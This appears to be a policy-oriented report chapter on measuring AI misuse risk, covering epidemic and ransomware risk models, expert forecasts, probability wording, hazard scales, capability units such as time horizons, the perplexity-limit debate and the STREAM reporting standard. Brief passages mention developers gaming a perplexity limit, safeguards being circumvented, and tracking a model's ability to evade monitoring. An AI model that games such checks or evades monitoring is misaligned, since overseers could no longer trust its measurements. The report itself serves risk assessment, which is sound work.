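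Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year without AI to 14,000 with it. Righetti ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range, and reported the median result. The 90% ranges are wide, from 146 to 35,000 deaths without AI and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. They extend much further above the median than below it, which pulls the average up. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common pattern for products of uncertain numbers, the average is roughly four times the median. An official weighing lives against costs would normally want the average, so "14,000 expected deaths" may understate what the risk model implies.

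Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. That is close agreement for a subject like this, though the reviewers had read Righetti's analysis first. In a separate survey, respondents split into two groups over whether anyone already knows of a virus design that would cause an epidemic, so the median would reflect almost nobody's opinion. Righetti gave that question little weight.

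### Asking experts for the total

Another method is to ask people for the overall probability without estimating each part. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

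The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions on which o3 later beat most experts. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to get round the safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. By these estimates, the company safeguards and the screening law would together remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds in that scenario.

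Expected deaths follow by multiplication. The study defined the event as more than 100,000 deaths, so using exactly 100,000 gives a floor. The last column instead uses 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's estimate for an epidemic of this kind:

| Situation | Annual chance | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic | At 2.5 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 |
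| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 |

The test result therefore raises the estimate by at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or by 30,000 on the larger assumption. In most years the actual number of these deaths would be zero.

Giving half of all non-experts the practical ability to make a virus is surely more dangerous than passing a written test about virology, yet the experts' median in the table is lower for the practical ability (1.25%) than for the test (1.5%). With 46 respondents this may be noise, but either way it is a good reason not to read much into the difference.

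Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk had risen fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute surveyed a different group later that year, the median was 0.3% again. The event in the new survey was, if anything, slightly broader, since it included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the second group worried less, or perhaps the test seemed less alarming once an AI had passed it. Either way, the 1.5% was an opinion about a hypothetical situation, and the later survey did not reproduce it after the condition came true.

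### Models of AI-enabled hacking

Hacking should be easier to model, because attacks are frequent and leave records. Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at the AI risk management group SaferAI, built nine risk models covering attacks from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model uses the same four factors as the formula above, with harm measured in dollars. They broke attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 kinds of action that attackers take, such as getting into a system, moving to other machines and stealing data.

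The researchers took the baseline from incident data, case studies and security companies' reports, and one expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate what AI changes, they used two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench, to ask experts questions of roughly this form: if an AI model can solve this problem but none harder, what is the chance that an attacker using the model gets through this step? Nine of the 43 invited experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

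Each expert had to make fifty estimates for a single scenario, which was too slow to repeat for the other eight. For those, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts. On ransomware, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

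AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Harm appeared to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most expensive outcomes. The second cause is an artefact of the method. The largest increase was for fraudulent emails, but that result depends almost entirely on judgement because neither set of hacking problems tests the ability to deceive people.

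The mix of measurement and judgement in the two most detailed risk models looks like this:

| Input | Epidemic started by a few people | Ransomware attacks on small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | US data on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | Sparse public data and expert review |
| Attempts | Judgement, from a few past cases and surveys | Sparse public data and expert review |
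| Success without AI | Judgement, on which experts disagree | Incident reports, which seldom cover failed attacks |
| Effect of AI | An assumed trial result, extended by judgement to other groups | Measured test scores, which nine experts turned into estimates |
| Loss per success | Records of natural pandemics | Reported costs, which vary widely between sources |

In the ransomware model, the AI test scores are the only input that researchers measured under controlled conditions. They date from 2025, when the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. The risk models also leave out any response by defenders and assume that attackers have full access to the AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. One of the things it lists that the field still needs to build is frameworks that connect AI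 capabilities to their effects on security and society.

### False precision

Many researchers distrust numbers like these. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk are immature and often speculative or weak in method. A figure such as 1.05% can make weak evidence look like a measurement. Righetti cites a long argument that predates AI over whether anyone should quantify terrorism at all, and notes that two analysts with similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions.

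Multiplying the inputs makes the problem worse. If each of six inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 15 in either direction (3 to the power √6). Righetti's range for deaths without AI is almost exactly that wide.

Uncertainty this large matters most when someone compares an estimate with a fixed limit. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that the scenario would meet the $100 billion definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. Valued in the same way, the 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from about $10 billion to $2.7 trillion, so the calculation cannot establish whether the risk is above or below the limit.

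Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, but they publish them because specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. An official who decides without numbers that a model is safe enough to release is still assuming something about how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed, and others can't check those assumptions unless they are written down. Righetti's risk model comes with an online calculator, so a sceptic can enter a lower number of would-be attackers and see how the result changes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

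This reply is right about hidden assumptions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since people will repeat a number and forget its range. The estimates are more useful for showing which inputs matter. In Righetti's baseline, most of the uncertainty comes from how many trained biologists would try to start an epidemic and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, and better AI tests wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about either. An official who wanted a firmer estimate might learn more by asking an intelligence agency how many biologists would try than by funding another benchmark.

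### How far to trust the forecasters

All these estimates depend on people's ability to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

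Some of the forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd, who writes about AI and was more bullish than most of a panel of forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the order of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

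The choice of forecasters makes a difference. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were fairly close on most tests. The largest error was on Cybench, one of the two tests behind SaferAI's models of hacking risk, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

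Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work, overestimating how well novices with AI would do. Before the results of the 2025 trial with 153 novices were released, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters came closest at 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them could be chance, but expertise in virology did not prevent a large error.

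Forecasters have tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it does, but in this one trial they overestimated how much practical help it would give. On the economy, Todd found that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. An official should be especially sceptical of a forecast that a dangerous capability is five years away. A conditional forecast, such as "if a model passes this test, the risk is 1.5%", is less prone to that mistake because it does not depend on when a model passes, although the survey results after o3 suggest that such forecasts have other problems.

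Experience will not settle whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate either. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. At 1.5% it is still 86%, so ten years without one would barely favour the lower estimate. The success of AI forecasters is only partly reassuring for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports using AI to make forecasts more cheaply, but researchers can score such forecasts only on questions whose outcomes are known.

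Forecasts of the inputs, by contrast, can be checked against results. After Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial's results, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Their later estimates were much closer together, perhaps partly because they had seen one another's answers.

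## Stating how likely, how severe and how certain

People can agree on the wording of an estimate without agreeing on the danger it describes. In March 1951 the US Office of National Estimates, which wrote joint forecasts for the American intelligence agencies, judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

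Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. One said 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the others fell in between. About twenty experts had worked on the draft and a committee of the agencies had reviewed it, apparently without anyone noticing the disagreement.

Kent's remedy was a chart that gave phrases a range of odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6. "Possible" had no odds, because Kent wanted analysts to keep it for events whose chances they could not estimate. Kent also wanted them never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought the chart gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Wark, describes a fellow analyst's survey that found general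 agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, and much disagreement about other phrases.

Several developers used the phrase "we cannot rule out" to explain new safeguards in 2025. Under Kent's rule, the phrase means the same as "possible", so it suits evaluators who have no idea of the odds, but not those who privately put the chance at about 20%.

### Likelihood, confidence and severity

American intelligence agencies did eventually adopt a scale like Kent's. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analytic writing, in its 2015 version. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a scale of its own. The same word can mean different things on each:

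| Term | Kent's chart | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | No separate band | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An analyst trained on the American scale could call a 40% chance of an attack "unlikely", while a climate scientist could use the same word for a 5% chance. Anyone who uses these words for a finding about AI therefore needs to give the probability range as well.

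The scales also work poorly for rare catastrophes, for which numbers are clearly better than words. In the survey of biosecurity experts, the median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Both figures fall below the lowest band on Kent's chart. On the IPCC's scale, the first is "exceptionally unlikely" and the second "very unlikely". Either phrase makes the risk sound negligible, although a 1.5% annual chance of a disaster of that size would matter to any health ministry.

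Both modern standards separate likelihood, the chance that something happens, from confidence, which is how good the grounds for that judgement are. IPCC authors grade confidence from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A 1% estimate from a dozen forecasters deserves much less confidence than a 1% estimate from centuries of flood records. An official given the forecasters' estimate has more reason to pay for better evidence before making an expensive decision.

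People easily confuse likelihood and confidence when they appear together. "We assess with low confidence that an attack is very unlikely" could reassure one reader and alarm another. Under Directive 203, American analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. IPCC authors often do, usually with the confidence level in brackets. The American rule seems safer for AI findings. A writer could put the chance of an attack at about 1% a year, then explain in a new sentence that confidence is low because nobody knows how many people would attempt one.

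Severity needs a definition too, because two people could both write that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and have very different events in mind. California's SB 53, the AI disclosure law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The biosecurity experts were asked about more than 100,000 deaths, a threshold 2,000 times as high.

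Severity also affects how readers interpret probability phrases. *Communicating environmental risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a worse outcome. "Unlikely" may therefore sound more probable in a sentence about a pandemic than in one about minor fraud.

### What readers make of the words

Psychologists have tested how well the IPCC's definitions work. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities the panel meant. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw the numerical range printed beside each probability phrase.

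Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely", which the IPCC defined as more than 90%, to mean considerably less than that, and "very unlikely" to mean considerably more than 10%. Access to the table of definitions did little to help, but printing the range beside each phrase brought readers' estimates closer to the intended values and to one another. Readers' existing views on climate change also affected how they interpreted the phrases.

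In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues published a larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The same drift towards 50% appeared across the samples, and printing the numerical range again reduced it. Writing "very likely (more than 90%)" instead of "very likely" adds only three words. But many readers still gave answers outside the range when it was in front of them.

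Most participants in these studies were members of the public, who were interpreting sentences and had no decision to make. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) instead tested national security professionals, a group closer to policymakers. They were given hypothetical decisions, with the probabilities either in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, which is some evidence against the fear that precise figures make officials rash. However, when professionals had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers made the weaker forecasters more overconfident.

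Writers may still hesitate to admit uncertainty in case readers stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. The topics included unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A vague verbal statement that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

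So an evaluator can probably publish an interval without putting readers off. But these experiments used official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics is 14,000 deaths a year, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000, and a minister may take a range that wide as an admission that nobody knows.

### The same number in different frames

A range can't correct the impression created by the way a writer states the central number. Here are five accurate descriptions of the experts' estimates:

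| Description | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | – | Five times the risk |
| Chance in one year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Chance of no epidemic in one year | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Average interval between epidemics | 333 years | 67 years |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | About 3% | About 14% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the annual chance. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same for a decade, which is doubtful for a technology that changes within months. The ten-year figure still helps people planning vaccine stocks or laboratory rules, which have to last for years. The 67-year interval is easy to misread, because an event with a 1.5% annual chance is as likely next year as in year 67.

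"Five times the risk" is the most alarming of these descriptions and the least useful alone, because it would also describe a rise from one in a billion to five in a billion. Medical researchers have studied the effect of such relative figures for decades. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies and found that people perceive a risk reduction as larger, and find it more persuasive, when they see it in relative terms.

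In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines told doctors that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. That was true, but the increase was from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did.

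Absolute numbers can also mislead, by making an increase in risk look small. A company could write that its model leaves a 98.5% chance of a year without an epidemic, which sounds safe but hides a fivefold increase in risk, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The fairest version gives both absolute figures over the same period, the number of deaths that counts as an epidemic, and then the ratio. It should also make clear that the 0.3% risk existed before the AI, so that readers don't blame the model for the whole 1.5%.

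### Hazard scales

The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, is a more compact way to describe a rare disaster. It rates the danger from an asteroid on a scale of 0 to 10 by combining the probability of a collision with its energy. Each level has a colour and a few sentences on who should pay attention. Level 1 is a routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. From level 5, contingency planning by governments may be warranted.

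Asteroid 2024 YR4 was a public test of the Torino scale. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile found it in late December 2024, and it was estimated to be between 40 and 90 metres across. By the end of January 2025, the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, which put it at level 3. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories, issued a formal notification. Space agencies met to discuss what to do, and astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid.

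NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it was below 0.3%, and by 24 February the asteroid was back at level 0. Astronomers expect the estimate to rise and then fall sharply when an asteroid is going to miss, but people who saw only the headlines may have thought the astronomers had panicked and then changed their minds.

Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long that includes the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. One more set of observations may leave the Earth outside the line, and the chance then falls almost to zero. The chance can therefore rise and then fall while the observations steadily improve.

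The scale worked well here. The asteroid stayed at level 3 while the estimate tripled, so officials did not get a new alert with each update. The standard description of level 3 also includes a warning that further observations will most likely lower the object to level 0. Governments responded mainly with meetings and telescope time, and none had to pay for a mission to deflect an asteroid that was going to miss. That response seems about right for a 3% chance of impact eight years away.

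America's colour-coded terrorism alert, introduced in 2002, shows what happens without these features. In nine years the alert never fell below the middle of its five levels, and it gave ordinary people little idea of what to do differently. The government replaced it in 2011.

AI risks would be harder to rate on a scale than asteroids are. An asteroid follows a known orbit whether or not anyone is watching, but criminals adapt and developers release new models. Better evidence about 2024 YR4 arrived within weeks, while a laboratory trial of an AI model takes months. Most importantly, a model's danger also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it. If a scale rated only capability, its ratings would keep rising as models improved, even if defences improved faster, and would probably end up stuck near the top like the terrorism alert.

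To be useful, an AI scale would have to rate a defined harm over a defined period, given the safeguards actually in place. It would also need an action for each level and a way to lower a rating. Someone other than the developer would probably have to assign the ratings.

One simpler version, published in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can go ahead with routine monitoring, a yellow one needs stronger protections and controlled release, and a red one should be halted. When the laboratory applied the framework that year, it placed no model in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, however, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and a colour is not much help when the evidence fits two of them.

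IMD, a Swiss business school, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight and had moved it to 20 minutes a year later. An official cannot derive a probability, a number of deaths or a decision from that nine-minute change. The clock may attract attention, but it is much less informative than the Chinese zones, which are at least linked to actions.

### Units for AI capability

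Without an accepted scale of danger, officials mostly see measures of capability, and the impression they get depends on the unit. Percentages are the most familiar. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knows the subjects can't score much above 93%. The small gain after 2023 therefore reflects the exam's ceiling and doesn't show that progress nearly stopped. Random guessing earns 25%, so a model with no knowledge of the subjects would score about 25% rather than zero.

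METR, the evaluation non-profit, uses a unit with no ceiling of that kind. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, which METR calls the model's time horizon, the chance is exactly 50%. METR found in its first study, from March 2025, that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold during the two years that a major law might take to pass.

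Time horizons stated in hours are easy to misunderstand. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. The model may finish such a task in minutes, but it fails too often to be relied on. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about 25 minutes at 80%. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, they were using the stricter kind of figure. A journalist who quoted the 50% figure instead could make the same model sound five times as capable.

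The unit shows the speed of change well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's measure beginning in October 2024, so a forecast based on the older trend would have underestimated progress. But a longer horizon on software tasks does not show that a model can do anything in biology, and the tasks are tidier than most real work.

Tests of hacking allow more concrete units. In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, after which anyone could run it privately. The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment gives the results in several forms:

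| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through The Last Ones (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |
| Browser flaws exploited to take full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

The Decoder covered this under the headline *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which emphasised the gap, while TechInformed's headline, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, emphasised the one success. Both are accurate. An official interested in competition between the US and China would want the first, but the second matters more to someone protecting a hospital network, because an attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

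The average of 17 steps does not show that success. If one run completed all 32 steps, the other nine must have averaged about 15. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that reaches step 17 does not necessarily have half the ability needed for a complete attack. One success in ten runs gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. The assessment includes plain statements of the test's limits. The network had no active defenders, contained a deliberate way in and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The assessment also includes a sentence that an official could use directly: Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

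AISI used a different unit, months behind the leading models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a separate analysis written before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released through most of 2025.

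The time by which open models trail closed ones is the most useful of these units for planning, because it gives defenders an idea of how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards. But it describes past progress, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The estimated lag also depends on which results are compared. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 did so in July, which puts Kimi K3 about three months behind. However, Kimi K3 trailed the leading models badly on average steps and did not take full control through any of the browser flaws.

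### A simple number and how to game it

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a single measure that developers could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in four every time has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

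OpenAI also published its own figures, which companies normally keep secret. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

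Perplexity is attractive to a government because it is one number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as an exam score does, and developers already measure it. But it doesn't measure harm. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which value, so an official who learns that a model has reached 0.70 cannot tell whether it can help someone make a virus.

This measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Much of the recent improvement came from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A government watching only this number would have seen little change from 2023 to late 2025, even though developers began adding safeguards against biological misuse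 during that time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first was the missing second stage. Kaplan compared losses with a capability index that combines many tests into one score. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

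Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, but it would be bad at predicting ordinary text. Suppose that one token in 500 contains a Z and that the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. With natural logarithms, this adds about 20.7 ÷ 500, or 0.04, to its log-perplexity, which is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

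A developer would not need such a crude trick. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare even when everyone is honest. Pachocki had acknowledged this problem, and also that the scores leave out later training and are only weakly linked to tests that officials could act on.

The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining gives even an honest company a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in which limits the industry adopts, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 support the first objection regardless of that interest. Kaplan would track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding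 up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. But perplexity seems more trustworthy as a published trend than as a limit. If a company must stop work when its model crosses a certain value, it has a strong reason to make the model look worse. A company that only publishes the number gains little by doing so.

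## What a written report must contain

Officials usually read about capability tests rather than watch them. They may read about a test in a developer's model report, which may run past a hundred pages, in a survey of the evidence written for governments, or in a one-page summary from an adviser. Each shorter document depends on a longer one, so if a model report leaves out how well human experts did on the same test, an adviser with an hour to write a summary is unlikely to find out.

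### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting its fuller one. Some criteria apply only in certain cases, such as when people rather than an AI model mark the answers. The information must be in the model report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere.

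| Group | The minimum a report must give | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability tested, who might misuse it and how; whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks it; one sample question and answer | Whether the test bears on the danger |
| Construction and marking (9) | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote the answer key. For human markers: qualifications, instructions, whether they marked blind, whether they agreed. For an AI marker: which model, its instructions, whether anyone checked its marks | Whether the score is reliable |
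| Elicitation (3) | Version tested and whether it is the released one; safeguards left on and any attempts to get round them; prompts, tools and other methods | Whether a determined user could get more out of the model |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score; a margin of error; results under other conditions, or a statement that nobody tried any | Whether a difference is more than chance |
| Baseline (5) | How many people took the test, their qualifications, scores, time and resources. If nobody did: the reason, and another comparison | Whether the score is high |
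| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and what the developer did about it; what evidence would have changed it; likely improvement in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreement | Whether the conclusion follows from the tests |

A score means little to an official without an explanation of which scores would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluators announce beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model cannot give expert laboratory advice, while a higher score would only call for more testing. They reason that the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the test would probably fail to help in the laboratory too.

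That holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, so a reader also needs the details of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, argues that without these details, a claim about a model applies only to the way the model was tested.

Averages can hide the most worrying result. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% but scores 68.8% in its best run. An attacker may need only one dangerous answer, so McCaslin and colleagues expect both figures to be useful in most cases.

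The criteria on interpretation would make a phrase like "we cannot rule out" more informative by requiring the developer to describe what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation in advance. It must disclose how long its safety staff had to consider the results, since staff had only hours or days before some past releases. It must also estimate how much the model might improve as people find better ways to use it over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if it is releasing the weights. Health officials could use that time to prepare.

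Developers can withhold hazardous details and still be believed if they show those details to an independent body, such as AISI, and include its confirmation in the report.

STREAM judges only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test of a dangerous model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for bringing together published test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test. An official should treat a high STREAM score as a sign that outsiders can check the work, and then ask whether any outsiders have checked it.

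### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM covers the test in detail but requires less information about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider format, in which evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their work. They would report what they tested and how, their expertise and background, the access, time and money they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the results. They would also state when a finding expires, for instance after the developer has substantially retrained the model.

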